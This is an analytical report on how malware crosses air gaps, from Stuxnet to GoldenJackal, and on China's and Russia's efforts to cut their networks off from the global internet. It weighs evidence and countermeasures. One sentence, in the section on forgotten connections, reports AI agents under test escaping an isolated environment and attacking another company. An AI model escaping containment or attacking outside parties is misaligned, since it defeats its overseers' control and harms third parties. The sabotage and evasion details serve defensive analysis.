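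The earliest version of Stuxnet that researchers have recovered was circulating by November 2007. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues found in *Stuxnet 0.5* that it spread only through project files, in which engineers keep a controller's program. An engineer who opened an infected file and later connected the same laptop to a controller unknowingly delivered the attack. In Langner's reconstruction, the attackers avoided the plant's own defenses by infecting the computers of contractors, who had weaker security and permission to enter.

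Versions of Stuxnet from 2009 and 2010 also copied themselves over local networks and on memory sticks, using Windows flaws that Microsoft hadn't yet fixed. Langner infers that the attackers had lost their direct route to people with access to the target and had to rely on chance contacts.

Symantec, the security company that published both *Stuxnet 0.5* and the earlier *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011), could reconstruct part of the journey because each copy kept a list of the computers infected before it. The dossier traces about 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones at five organizations, all with a presence in Iran. At one of them, somebody plugged the same infected memory stick into three computers. The time between the attackers' finishing a version and its first infection ranged from 12 hours to four weeks, with a median of 26 days. The program then still had to get to the controllers,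 which could have taken months, according to Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*

The attackers had little control over where else Stuxnet spread. By September 2010 Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60% of them in Iran. Langner thinks the contractors carried it to their other clients, some of whom had remote connections to offices abroad, though a popular account blames a programming error. Stuxnet became public after a Belarusian antivirus company came across a copy in June 2010.

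Stuxnet could operate without outside instructions because the attackers had put everything it needed inside the program. It read the labels engineers had given to valves and sensors and went ahead only if they matched the layout of Natanz. The 2007 version then waited for the cascades to run steadily, which could take about 30 days. During the attack, it replayed 21 seconds of earlier, normal readings to the control room while gas pressure in the centrifuges rose. Infected computers on the same network could also pass updates to one another, so a single memory stick could bring a new version to all of them.

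This independence meant that the attackers couldn't call off the attack, because Stuxnet's code had no way to receive an order to stop once it was on the controllers. In August 2010 Iran's national telecommunications provider blocked traffic to the attackers' servers. The attackers lost what influence they still had over the infected computers, but Stuxnet kept running.

### How much the attackers had to know

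The 2007 version checked for cascades with 15 stages and the expected number of centrifuges in each. The later version looked for particular models of the devices that control motor speed. Albright and colleagues point out that even the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visited Natanz regularly, didn't know which models the plant used.

Langner argues that, besides knowing the layout, the attackers must have tested their software on a working cascade filled with uranium gas, because empty centrifuges respond differently to changes in pressure and speed. Symantec guessed that the programming alone took five to ten core developers about six months, but it calls its whole account of the preparations speculation.

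This knowledge could also go out of date. Iran later changed the number of centrifuges and stages in its cascades, and Langner says those changes would have made the pressure attack useless. An attacker with a live connection could have noticed the changes and adjusted, but one without a connection depends on the plant staying as it was when the spies described it.

An attack on an isolated plant could take less effort than Stuxnet did. Stuxnet's makers wanted to wear out machines slowly without being discovered. Langner expected later attackers to give up that precision and attack many targets instead, because power stations and chemical plants use similar controllers from a handful of suppliers. An attacker who only wants to stop many waterworks, and doesn't mind if the attack is obvious, needs to learn much less about each one. But the attacker still has to get the software into every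 waterworks, which requires many separate deliveries if they are all isolated.

### The disputed damage

The 2009 version changed the centrifuges' speed instead of their gas pressure. It raised the speed by about a third for 15 minutes, and roughly a month later it slowed the centrifuges almost to a stop, or tried to, before speeding them up again. Either change could break a rotor.

The main evidence that Stuxnet worked comes from IAEA inspection reports. Between November 2009 and late January 2010, Iran disconnected 11 of the 18 cascades in one section of the Natanz plant, and Albright and colleagues estimate that it replaced about 1,000 centrifuges. Up to 10% of centrifuges normally broke each year, which is at most about 220 in three months for the 8,692 that Iran had installed by November. Losing 1,000 in that time would be more than four times the normal rate.

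A bad batch of parts could also explain the losses. Albright and colleagues considered this in December 2010 and found it hard to see why faulty machines would have lasted so long before failing, but they called Stuxnet only a possible cause. By February 2011, their institute believed Stuxnet had destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, according to Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011). In October, the institute stated this as a fact (Institute for Science and International Security, 2011).

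Even if Stuxnet broke all of those centrifuges, it is unclear how much that delayed Iran. The plant's output of enriched uranium rose in the same three months. *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (Barzashka, 2013) calls the evidence of an impact "circumstantial and inconclusive" and suggests that the episode may even have benefited Tehran. The Cato Institute notes that Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. But Langner estimates a setback of two years. The growing stock doesn't refute his estimate, because it might have grown faster without the attack. He admits, however, that nobody outside Iran knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected.

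Iran's President Ahmadinejad and the head of its atomic energy organization both had reasons to play down the attack, and their accounts didn't quite agree. Ahmadinejad said the software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges, while the head of the organization said his staff had caught it before it did any harm.

Stuxnet's modest damage doesn't show that isolated plants are safe. Langner believes the attackers could have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once but chose not to, partly because Iranian engineers would then have found the cause. Iran could also absorb the losses because, in the summer of 2010, it had about 4,000 centrifuges running and another 5,000 in storage. Few water or power companies keep more spare machines than working ones, so a similar attack could disrupt them for much longer.

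### Spying by memory stick

Most known attacks on isolated systems steal information. In 2008 a program called Agent.BTZ got into American military networks, including classified ones. William Lynn, then deputy secretary of defense, gave the official account in *Foreign Affairs* in 2010. Someone had plugged an infected flash drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East, and the program spread through networks run by US Central Command. Lynn blamed a foreign intelligence agency he didn't name. He wrote that the program was ready to send military plans to its operators, but he didn't say that it had sent any. The Pentagon banned flash drives for more than a year, which greatly inconvenienced units that used them every day.

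The Slovak security company ESET (2021) reviewed every known set of malicious tools that could carry information across an air gap. It found 17 from a period of about 15 years, and Agent.BTZ is one of the better known. All were for espionage, and at least one could also carry out sabotage. All ran on Windows and used USB drives to cross the gap. More than three quarters relied on shortcut files or on the Windows feature that starts programs automatically from a drive. ESET attributes all of the tools to groups with the resources for long, targeted campaigns, though specialists disagree about who made some of them, including Agent.BTZ.

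These tools gave attackers much less control than an ordinary intrusion would. About half could only send information out, so the attackers had to decide beforehand which files to take. Most of the tools that could also receive commands accepted only a few simple ones, such as a command to copy files whose names matched a pattern.

ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) describes a spying group that ESET has not linked to any government. GoldenJackal attacked isolated computers at a South Asian country's embassy in Belarus from 2019, and it repeatedly attacked a government organization in an EU country between May 2022 and March 2024. The group built two separate toolsets for isolated systems in five years, which ESET considers unusual.

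At the embassy, the attack began on a computer with internet access. When somebody plugged in a USB drive, the software copied itself to the drive, probably disguised as a folder so that a user would open it on the isolated machine. There the software saved a description of the machine on the drive. When the drive was plugged back into the online computer, the software sent the description to the attackers and downloaded more programs for the isolated machine. The drive carried those programs over on its next trip, and this time they started without anyone having to open anything.

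Suppose a clerk takes the drive to the isolated machine every Monday and brings it back every Friday. The drive carries the infection in on the first Monday and the description out on the first Friday. The attackers' programs go in on the second Monday, so the first stolen documents arrive on the second Friday at the earliest, 11 days after the first crossing. Every later instruction takes up to a week to arrive, and nothing crosses in either direction while the clerk is on holiday.

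Part of this reconstruction is guesswork. ESET never found the component that first copied the software onto the drives, or the one that must have copied documents from the isolated machine. It also couldn't establish how the attackers got into the online computer. ESET also couldn't fully explain Ramsay, a spying program it discovered in 2020. Ramsay hid copies of itself in program files on removable drives and gathered documents on the machines it infected, but ESET couldn't work out how the documents got back to the attackers, according to the account Schneier relays in *Ramsay Malware*.

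### The ways in and how to close them

Removable drives appear to be almost the only way across an air gap in ESET's figures, partly because of what ESET chose to count. Several routes can also overlap in one attack, as they did at Natanz.

| Way in | Where it appears | Speed and reliability | Main countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removable media | All 17 toolsets in ESET's review | As slow as the people who carry the drives | Block unknown drives and stop programs from running off them |
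| Maintenance laptops | Stuxnet | Depends on the right engineer visiting the right machine | Laptops that belong to the plant and never leave it |
| Suppliers and updates | Stuxnet's contractors; reported tampering with parts for Natanz | Slow, and likely to infect other customers too | Test software and parts before installing them |
| Insiders | A minority of the toolsets in ESET's review | Quick once someone is in place, but recruiting takes time | Require two people for sensitive work |
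| Forgotten connections | Outside ESET's definition | As fast as any remote attack until someone finds the link | Map every link and test the plant from outside |

Blocking USB drives would have stopped most of the known tools, but an isolated plant still needs software updates. Each delivery by staff gives an attacker an opportunity, but without updates old flaws stay open, and Microsoft has patched more than ten critical flaws of the shortcut-file type in about a decade. A reasonable compromise is to check files on a separate computer, bring them in on write-once discs, and destroy the discs afterwards. An infected disc could still do harm, but it couldn't carry anything back, so an exchange like GoldenJackal's would end after the first trip.

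Stopping data from leaving an isolated network wouldn't have stopped Stuxnet, which didn't need to send anything back. The 2007 version also looked so much like a normal project file that Langner doubts anyone could have recognized it at the time without an extreme effort. Checking incoming files isn't enough, so engineers also have to compare the program running on a controller with a trusted copy. They need to do this from a clean computer, because Stuxnet hid its changes from anyone who looked from an infected one.

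Langner goes further and sees the emphasis on air gaps, antivirus software and patches as one sign that people had misunderstood the attack. He is right that none of these stops a contractor from carrying malware in. At the controllers, Stuxnet used legitimate functions rather than programming errors, so there was nothing for a patch to fix. But his analysis also shows that the air gap forced the attackers to find carriers, write software that could act alone, test it on a copy of the plant and give up any chance of stopping it. Superior AI might shorten some of that work, but the attackers would still have to wait for the contractor to arrive.

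Suppliers can also deliver sabotaged equipment, so an attack may not need any malicious software from outside. Albright and colleagues mention reports that a foreign intelligence service had tampered with Turkish-made power supplies for centrifuge motors at a smaller plant in Natanz. Testing might catch such a part if it fails soon, but not if it works for a year first.

Most of the insiders in these cases did not know they were helping. Deliberate helpers seem to be rarer. ESET infers their presence from a few toolsets that had no online component, so someone on site must have prepared the drive, started the program and collected the results. This route is the hardest to close with technology, because such a person may be authorized to use the machine. Requiring two people for any change to a controller would at least force the attacker to recruit or deceive both.

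ESET's count excludes forgotten connections because it covers only tools with an offline way of communicating. If an attacker comes in through a modem that nobody remembered, the case is recorded as an ordinary intrusion, since the system turns out not to have been air-gapped. It is therefore unclear how often this happens, but it would be the most attractive of the five routes for an attacker with superior AI, because it is the only one that allows live control. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their supposedly isolated environment and attacked the company Hugging Face, but the barrier that failed was a software setting, not a physical gap.

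### Leaks through sound, light and radio

Mordechai Guri and his team at Ben-Gurion University in Israel have also demonstrated many ways to leak information from an isolated computer without a cable or drive. Typically, software on the computer makes it emit a faint signal, for example by changing the sound of a fan, the blinking of a light or the radio noise from a component. A nearby microphone, camera or antenna then picks up the signal.

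These experiments get a lot of attention, but most deal with moving data out of a machine that the attacker has already infected, and don't cover how the malware got there. ESET found no publicly documented attack that used such a channel, although some have been claimed.

Slow channels are also a poor way to steal documents. At an illustrative rate of ten bits a second, sending one megabyte would take more than nine days. A saboteur might need to send much less data, since a single bit is enough to report that the software has reached its target. Shielding rooms and keeping phones out of them may therefore be worthwhile at a few very sensitive sites. For all other sites, ESET seems right to advise dealing first with the methods attackers are known to use.

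### Breaches that nobody found

ESET learns about new malware largely from reports that its products send from customers' computers, and an isolated computer doesn't send any. Several of the 17 toolsets had been in use for many years before anyone exposed them. The security company Darktrace notes that isolation can also hinder the investigation after a discovery, because outside specialists can't easily connect to the network.

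Someone submitted a copy of the 2007 version of Stuxnet to a public scanning service that November, but no antivirus company understood what it was. Langner thinks researchers might never have recognized it if the later version hadn't been so conspicuous. McDonald and colleagues say other versions existed that nobody has recovered.

Vault 7, a collection of leaked CIA documents, offers a rough check on how many air-gap attack tools researchers miss. The documents describe three of ESET's 17 toolsets as operating at some time between 2013 and 2016, but ESET has never found a copy of any of them outside the leak. If researchers had a 90% chance of finding any given tool, they would miss all three only once in a thousand times. With a 50% chance, they would do so one time in eight. Three tools from one source are a tiny sample, and the CIA may hardly have used them, but the result is hard to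 reconcile with the idea that researchers eventually find nearly all such tools.

Failed attacks are also missing from the published cases. If an infected drive ends up in a drawer, or a contractor loses the job before the next visit, there is usually nothing to report. Without knowing how many attempts failed, nobody can calculate how often air gaps work, and the published cases could make them look more or less effective than they are.

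The lack of sabotage cases after Stuxnet is especially hard to interpret because software planted in advance to stop a city's pumps has nothing to send out before it acts. A spying tool, by contrast, has to send documents home repeatedly, and someone may notice any of those transfers.

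## Cutting a country off from the global internet in China and Russia

If an operator isolates a plant but misses one modem, an attacker still has a route in. A government can cut most such routes for every plant at once by closing the country's links to foreign networks. China and Russia have built much of the equipment to do this, largely to control what their citizens can read and say, and Russia has repeatedly tested whether its part of the internet can run on its own.

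### Stopping traffic at the gateways

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks. Each network uses the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can reach, and the neighbours pass the announcement on. Within minutes, a router in Brazil has a route for data meant for a bank in Kazan.

A government can have the gateways withdraw these announcements. Routers abroad then have no route to the bank and drop the data. Alternatively, the gateways can keep announcing the addresses and discard whatever arrives, without notifying the sender. Iran has used both methods, according to *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026). In the 2019 shutdown, the share of Iran's address blocks with a route from abroad fell from 85.1% to as little as 54.7%. In the 2022 and 2026 shutdowns,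 the share stayed between 80% and 88%, while the gateway silently discarded the traffic.

Silent discard lets officials allow a few chosen addresses through and reopen the network without waiting for the rest of the world to relearn its routes. It also hides the closure from anyone who watches only route announcements. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) had to combine several kinds of measurement to identify the method. Almost no Iranian computers answered test signals from abroad, although about 98% of the address space still had routes. So if Russia's routes stay up during an isolation test, that is little evidence that data is still flowing.

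Withdrawing a country's own routes stops data from coming in but not from going out, because the gateways still have routes to foreign networks. Most ordinary software would fail anyway because it waits for a reply, but a spying program written to work without replies could keep sending documents abroad. A government that fears theft as well as sabotage would have to discard outgoing traffic too.

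Neither method affects links that bypass the gateways, such as a satellite terminal on an office roof or a mobile phone that connects to a mast across the border, and an attacker may need only one such link.

### What has to work without foreign servers

A closed network is useful only if the country's own services keep running on it, and many of them rely on computers abroad. They commonly depend on the domain name system (DNS), which translates a name such as a bank's web address into the numerical address that routers use. The root, at the top of this system, is a short list of the servers responsible for each ending, such as .ru or .cn. Most of the organizations that run the root are American, though many of them keep copies in other countries.

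A national name system is a domestic copy of this list and of the directories below it that local internet providers consult instead of the originals. Whoever edits the copy can also make a site unreachable for those providers' customers. According to Rodeheffer's *Russian Directive Expands Internet Control*, Roskomnadzor, Russia's communications regulator, tried this in February 2026 by deleting YouTube from the national name servers.

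Foreign dependencies don't all fail at the same time after a complete cut:

| Dependency | When it fails | Domestic replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Sites and apps hosted abroad | At once | Servers inside the country |
| Name lookups | Up to two days later where providers have stored the root's answers, and about a week later where they use a domestic copy of the root that no longer gets updates | A national name system |
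| Certificates, which let a browser check that a site is genuine | When they expire, which for new ones is at most 200 days after issue | A national certificate authority that browsers trust |
| Software updates | Nothing stops at first, but known flaws stay open | Domestic software, or updates that officials import and check |

Companies often don't know how much they depend on foreign hosting. In 2018 Roskomnadzor tried to cut off the messaging app Telegram by blocking millions of internet addresses it might be using. According to Peterstam's *The Slow Death of the Russian Internet* (2026), supermarket scanning systems, ticket bookings and even government websites failed, while Telegram kept working almost normally. The services that failed probably used the same foreign hosting companies as Telegram. Russia lifted the ban in 2020.

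Foreign companies and governments can also end these dependencies. *Network Responses to Russia's Invasion of Ukraine in 2022* (Ramesh, Sundara Raman and colleagues, 2023) describes restrictions that foreign actors imposed on Russia, alongside those that Russia imposed on its own citizens and on the outside world. Russia set up a national certificate authority in 2022, after Western ones stopped serving some Russian sites. Few browsers other than Russian ones trust it. A national authority also creates a new risk, because an intruder who took it over could impersonate any site to browsers that trust it.

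Software updates are the hardest to replace. Russians use foreign traffic to update Android and iOS phones, an expert told Forbes, according to UA.News' *Russia is preparing to impose restrictions on international internet traffic*. In a long closure, developers abroad would keep finding and fixing flaws, perhaps with AI, and attackers would learn from each published fix about a weakness still open inside the closed country. They would still need access to the phones, which software they had planted earlier could provide.

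Foreign traffic can even be hard to identify. Leonid Konik of ComNews Research pointed out in the same article that data travelling between two places in Russia often passes through other countries, so limits on foreign traffic could disrupt domestic connections. Engineers would have to find these routes and lay or rent domestic lines to replace them before a closure.

### China's gateways and the Great Firewall

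China is better placed than Russia to close its network. A 1996 regulation requires all international internet traffic to go through state-provided channels. A few state-owned carriers run the gateways, so the government would need to order only those companies to shut down access.

The Great Firewall filters traffic at such choke points. It took decades to build, according to *TSPU* (Xue, Mixon-Baca and colleagues, 2022), a study of the Russian filtering system of that name. The Great Firewall can give false answers to name lookups, block particular addresses, and look for forbidden names in the unencrypted first part of a connection. When it finds one, it often sends both computers a forged "reset", a message that normally means the other side has ended the connection. It also connects to suspected entry points to Tor, a network that hides what its users visit, to check them.

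The firewall has also made China less dependent on foreign services. It has blocked Google, Facebook and many others for years, so most people in China search, chat, shop and pay through Chinese companies with servers in the country. Beijing could close the gateways without interrupting much of this activity, though exporters, airlines and researchers would suffer immediately. In a crisis, these domestic services may be a greater advantage than the filtering equipment. They took many years and a large home market to develop, so a smaller country could hardly copy them during a crisis.

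After deadly riots in Urumqi in July 2009, the Chinese authorities disconnected Xinjiang, a region of more than 20 million people, for about ten months. Some local sites still worked, but residents lost access even to most sites in the rest of China. The closure shows that a determined government can keep a region disconnected for most of a year. It is weaker evidence about disconnecting the whole country, because banks, ministries and software companies elsewhere in China stayed online and could support Xinjiang. It also did not test defense against intruders, since the authorities were trying to stop unrest.

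The firewall interrupted a much larger part of the country's foreign traffic on 20 August 2025, for about 74 minutes from 00:34 Beijing time. Wu (2025), in *Analysis of the GFW's Unconditional Port 443 Block on August 20, 2025*, tested connections from a computer in Beijing and from several places abroad during the interruption. The firewall was sending forged resets to every connection on port 443. A port number identifies the service that incoming data is for, and encrypted websites use 443. Other common ports, including 22, 80 and 8443, still worked.

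The cause is unknown. The forged messages didn't match those of any firewall device that researchers had catalogued, so Wu suggests they came from either a new device or a known one in a new or faulty configuration. Someone may have been testing an emergency closure, but the evidence fits a maintenance mistake equally well. TechRadar's *China cut itself off from the global internet for an hour* (2025) lists Apple and Tesla among the companies whose services suffered because they relied on servers abroad. If so, even China's relatively self-sufficient internet depended on foreign servers enough for an hour's disconnection in the middle of the night to disrupt some services.

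### Intruders behind the firewall

The August interruption wouldn't have stopped a capable intruder, who could have used another port. Even on port 443, the resets might not have been enough. In one of Wu's recordings, the computer in Beijing received three forged resets and closed the connection, but the firewall didn't block the foreign server's genuine reply, which arrived about a tenth of a second later.

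An ordinary browser drops its connection when it receives a reset from the firewall, but an attacker controls the software at both ends of a remote control channel and can program it to ignore resets. In 2006 Clayton, Murdoch and Watson showed that two computers could get past the firewall's keyword filter this way, as *Large-scale Spatiotemporal Characterization of Inconsistencies in the World's Largest Firewall* (2014) recounts. Researchers have since found many other ways around the filters. The firewall has changed a great deal since 2006 and can also block addresses outright, but its job is still censorship, not intrusion defense. A censor succeeds if most people can't easily open a forbidden site, whereas a power grid's defenders have to worry about the few experts who can get around the filters.

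The filters also target banned topics and sites, so they can miss an intruder's commands, which don't need to involve either. The commands can go to a rented server with no history, inside an encrypted connection that looks like a company's normal business with a foreign supplier. Blocking all such connections would stop the intruder, but it would also stop legitimate trade, so a country at peace leaves them open.

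Beijing's own accusations indicate that foreign hackers still get into Chinese networks. In October 2025 the Ministry of State Security said that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had broken into the National Time Service Center, which keeps China's standard time. By the ministry's account, the attackers began in 2022 with some employees' foreign-made phones, later used stolen passwords to enter the centre's computers, and then attacked its internal network with 42 tools. Power grids and banks rely on accurate time signals, so the attackers could have used this access for sabotage. In 2022 Chinese investigators had made a similar accusation about Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does military research.

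The Chinese government has an interest in portraying itself as a victim of American hacking, so these claims need some caution. But they make its own defenses look weak. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked also describe how the NSA got into the networks of the Chinese equipment maker Huawei. These cases concern everyday filtering, which leaves most foreign connections open, so they don't show that a full closure would fail, only that an intruder could already be inside when the gateways close.

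### Russia's law and its filtering boxes

Russia started from a much less centralized network, with thousands of private internet providers and many links abroad. The "sovereign internet" law, signed in May 2019 and in force since 1 November 2019, put these providers and links under central control. It appoints Roskomnadzor to protect the network's "stability, security, and integrity" and provides for an alternative domain name system. It also requires operators to install filtering boxes that Roskomnadzor supplies and controls, known by the Russian abbreviation TSPU ("technical measures to combat threats").

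Russia's filtering boxes use deep packet inspection, which examines the contents of traffic as well as its destination. Roya Ensafi, who co-wrote the paper *TSPU*, estimated that each box cost a few thousand dollars, according to the University of Michigan's *How Russia's online censorship could jeopardize internet freedom worldwide* (2019). In March 2021 the government used the system openly for the first time, to slow down Twitter. Every provider that researchers tested slowed it in much the same way, which suggested that the slowdown was centrally controlled.

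By 2022, Russia had spent less than three years installing the boxes, and they were already widespread. Xue and colleagues probed four million internet addresses in Russia and found that more than a million, in 650 networks, were behind at least one box. About 70% of those addresses were within two network steps of a box.

In principle, boxes near the users are better suited to defense than filters at the border. They sit in the path of the traffic, so they can drop data themselves, whereas a forged reset relies on the computers to close the connection. They can also separate one part of the country from another. If an infected computer in Omsk began attacking pumping stations in Perm, boxes at the two providers might cut the connection, which a closed border gateway couldn't do.

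The boxes that Xue and colleagues measured didn't work as a defense against attacks from abroad. They blocked only connections that started inside Russia, so an attacker abroad could still connect to a Russian server. The researchers found little or no filtering on the servers they rented in Russian data centres, but heavy filtering on all three of their home connections. An attacker who controlled both ends of a connection could also exempt it from blocking by sending certain unusual sequences of messages. Roskomnadzor may have changed these settings since 2022, but they fit a system for controlling what people in Russia can see.

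The boxes could even help an attacker. One company, RDP.RU, makes them, and one agency controls them. A rival whose AI found a flaw in the boxes or took over the central controls might be able to read traffic all over Russia, change it, or shut the network down, without having to attack thousands of differently run networks. China's power companies take a similar risk by buying only approved security devices, though in Russia an attacker might also be able to use the central controls.

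Russia has a separate system for finding intruders, GosSOPKA, through which companies and agencies report attacks to a national centre. Rodeheffer writes that 2,300 organizations had joined by December 2021 and another 670 joined in the next eight months. It now covers all state computer systems, including those of towns. Russian specialists worry that it will not have enough people to handle the incoming data, since many experts have emigrated or gone to the front.

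### The isolation tests from 2019 to 2024

The 2019 law requires annual tests. The first one that officials presented to the public ran for several days on specially designated networks and ended on 23 December 2019. The communications ministry declared that agencies and operators were ready to respond to threats (*Russia's Internet Is Ready for Isolation, Officials Say After Partial Shutdown*, The Moscow Times, 2019). But a ministry presentation obtained by the newspaper Vedomosti showed that 62.5% of simulated attacks through the SS7 protocol and 50% of those through the Diameter protocol had succeeded.

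Phone companies use SS7 and Diameter to exchange information about calls, texts and roaming customers. An attacker who gets into these exchanges can sometimes locate a phone or intercept its messages. Even if foreign websites are blocked, this route stays open as long as Russian phone companies handle roaming with foreign ones. The number of attempts behind the 62.5% success rate isn't public and may have been as few as eight. Still, this is the most useful published result from any of the tests, because it is the only one that includes an attacker, though a simulated one.

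An earlier trial that autumn tested the filtering boxes in the Urals. Its problems became public in February 2020, when the news site RBC obtained the providers' reports to the government. According to The Moscow Times' *Glitches Mar Russia's Internet Isolation Test* (2020), the providers installed the equipment in August and September and switched it on for short periods in November. Five providers reported slow connections, poor signals or temporary outages, at least one couldn't block Telegram, and at least three had no trouble. These reports are fairly credible because the providers had little reason to admit failures to their regulator. However, they cover only the filtering boxes, not disconnection from the rest of the world.

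The government postponed the 2020 test because of the pandemic and held the next one from 15 June to 15 July 2021. Participants included the state company Rostelecom and the four large mobile operators. In The Moscow Times' *Russia 'Successfully Disconnected' From World Wide Web in Tests* (2021), one unnamed source cited by RBC said that the test examined the ability to disconnect the Russian internet physically, and another said that officials had provisionally judged it a success. The Kremlin confirmed only that tests had taken place.

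Ordinary users apparently noticed no disruption, which is a reason to doubt the headline. If the operators had cut all foreign traffic for even an hour during the day, millions of people would have lost YouTube and Instagram, which were still available in Russia. The test probably involved separate equipment, a few links, or very brief cuts. The sources' claims came without any independent measurement of a national cut.

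In October 2023, people in parts of Dagestan and Chechnya lost internet access after a mob at the Makhachkala airport searched for passengers arriving from Israel. Peterstam reports that Ellko, a local provider, described the blackout as part of an exercise with Roskomnadzor to develop scenarios for cutting off foreign sites. Given the timing, officials may have used the exercise as cover for suppressing unrest, or they may have taken the unrest as an occasion to run one. In either case, the provider's statement is weak evidence of how well the region functioned without foreign connections.

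Russia's clearest test was in December 2024, in Dagestan, Chechnya and Ingushetia. The Record's *Russia disrupts internet access in multiple regions to test 'sovereign internet'* (2024) reports that Roskomnadzor acknowledged the trial. NetBlocks, an independent monitoring group, measured a disruption of nearly 24 hours in Dagestan. Users lost YouTube, Google, WhatsApp and Telegram. Local media reported that virtual private networks (VPNs), which usually get around blocking by sending traffic through a server abroad, didn't restore access. This suggests the authorities blocked foreign traffic in general, not just a list of sites.

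Some services of Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, failed too. Roskomnadzor had said the trial would test whether key foreign and domestic services could continue despite outside interference. By that standard the result was mixed at best. Yandex's services may have needed something from a foreign server, or the filters may have blocked them by mistake, and the two faults would need different repairs. In a real closure, such problems would have appeared across the country at once, so it was useful to find them in a one-day trial in one region.

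### Mobile shutdowns and whitelists since 2025

In the spring of 2025, the authorities began cutting mobile internet in much of Russia. The first large wave, around Victory Day in May, affected about 40 regions, according to *Internet on melkein loppunut Moskovan keskustasta* from the Finnish news site Verkkouutiset. To keep daily life going during shutdowns, the government introduced a whitelist that includes government sites, banks, taxi apps and online shops. By December 2025, the list had just over 50 services. Companies on it must be registered in Russia, keep their equipment there and share user data with the state.

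New Russian rules made the shutdowns easier to order. A law of 20 February 2026 requires operators to cut connections when the Federal Security Service (FSB) demands it. A directive in force since 1 March lets Roskomnadzor take over the routing of national traffic in a crisis or cyberattack, once a committee of the digital ministry, the FSB and Roskomnadzor decides on it. Russia has thus settled in advance who can order a disconnection, as Western agencies urge plant operators to do.

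That month, mobile shutdowns reached central Moscow and St Petersburg, where they lasted almost three weeks and varied from street to street. RBC-Ukraine's *"Цифровий ГУЛАГ" від ФСБ*, which draws on Reuters and the Financial Times, reports complaints of mobile shutdowns from 67 regions in March and whitelists in 72. A lawyer told the Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *Подмосковье присоединяется к столице*, that even sites and apps on the whitelist had sometimes failed. The cause could be the same as in Dagestan, since a bank's app may be on the list but depend on a foreign server that isn't.

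The shutdowns continued through the autumn. Pedler (2026), in *Map shows scale of Russia's growing internet crackdown*, reports 80 disruptions in 36 regions between 15 September and 20 October, or about two a day. Some lasted a few hours and others two or three days. Amnezia, the company that counted them, sells VPNs and so has a commercial interest in the subject. It also found that some shutdowns now began in several regions or at several operators at once. A national closure would need this kind of central coordination.

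From 27 to 29 October, the government restricted mobile internet in central Moscow during two international summits. It announced the restrictions beforehand and said that voice calls, Wi-Fi and whitelisted sites would keep working, according to Antoniuk's *Moscow faces internet disruptions as foreign leaders gather for summits* (2026). On 23 November, people in Moscow and St Petersburg reported trouble with mobile and home internet, with complaints peaking around 8 a.m. The cause was unknown, according to Meduza's *Moscow and St. Petersburg residents report disruptions to mobile and home internet* (2026). BlackSeaNews, in *Москву и Петербург накрыли массовые отключения интернета* (2026), relays complaints that some whitelisted sites also failed to open that day. Either an isolation test or a fault could have caused this, but no official seems to have announced a nationwide isolation test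 in the second half of 2026.

The Russian government denies that it plans to leave the global internet. Sergei Boyarskii, who chairs the parliamentary committee on information policy, said in November 2025 that Russia was "not going on the path of China". Another member of parliament said that Russia would disconnect fully only if foreigners interfered in the September 2026 elections, and only temporarily. Russia's electronic communications association has estimated that a fully separate Russian internet could be ready in 2028. If that estimate is right, the tests so far cannot have been of a complete system.

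### Censorship, drones and protection from attack

Russian officials have given several reasons for these measures, and those reasons call for different kinds of cuts. Ukrainian drones can use Russian mobile networks to communicate with their pilots. Cutting mobile data where the drones are flying breaks that link, and so does a whitelist if the drone can't reach its pilot through an approved service. Drones don't use home broadband, so the pattern Amnezia observed, in which mobile service fails while wired connections often remain, is consistent with drone defense.

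Drone defense doesn't explain other measures. OSW's *Russia accelerates internet shutdowns* (2026), an analysis from a Polish research institute, reports that the authorities also slowed fibre-optic broadband in St Petersburg. They blocked Telegram nationwide in April 2026 and have been steering people towards Max, a messaging app the state can monitor. OSW sees drone defense largely as a pretext for isolating Russians from independent news and from one another. Chatham House's *Moscow internet blackouts* (2026) takes a similar view but accepts that drones are probably part of the official reasoning. The two motives can coexist, since a shutdown that security services order because of a drone can also let censors test their whitelist.

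Cutting the internet to defend against drones can also block air-raid warnings. The governor of Belgorod, a region on the Ukrainian border, warned that shutdowns could cause needless deaths because people there rely on the internet for attack alerts.

A mobile shutdown is almost the opposite of what protection from digital attack would require. Power stations, banks and ministries mostly use wired connections, so a government worried about intruders would first block foreign traffic on those and could leave people's phones alone. The stated purpose of the 2019 law is defense against foreign attack, and OSW raises the possibility that Russia is reducing its digital links before escalating against the EU and NATO, to limit the effect of retaliation. OSW's evidence is that the Moscow shutdowns were chaotic and came without warning to businesses. This is weak evidence, because haste, inexperience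 or indifference to business could explain the chaos equally well.

Still, the same order that blocks a forbidden app in every region could block all foreign traffic to the power grid, if the boxes that carry it out also cover the grid's connections. The 2022 measurements give some reason to doubt that they do. Regular shutdowns also give operators practice in carrying out orders quickly and give companies a strong reason to move their servers to Russia.

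### What a test without an attacker can prove

A planned closure can show whether the order reaches operators, the equipment carries it out and the network comes back. It can also reveal hidden dependencies, as with Yandex in Dagestan. But a short test misses slow failures, as it does in a single plant. A provider that stores the root servers' answers for two days would pass a 24-hour test even if the national name system did not work. Participants also know the date in advance, so they can renew certificates, call in extra staff and postpone risky work.

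The absence of an attack during a disconnection test is hardly any evidence that disconnection protects a country. If a country suffers a serious attack from abroad once a year on average, at random times, the chance that a given month passes without one is about 92% even with the gateways open.

To learn more, a government could hire its own attackers. Some weeks before a closure, they would secretly plant harmless software in a few ministries and utilities and connect it to a control server abroad. When the gateways closed, they would try to regain control through satellite links, roaming phones, whitelisted companies and any other route they could find. They would also set some programs to run on a timer, to see whether anyone noticed them. The closure should start without notice and last at least several weeks, so that stored answers and some certificates expire.

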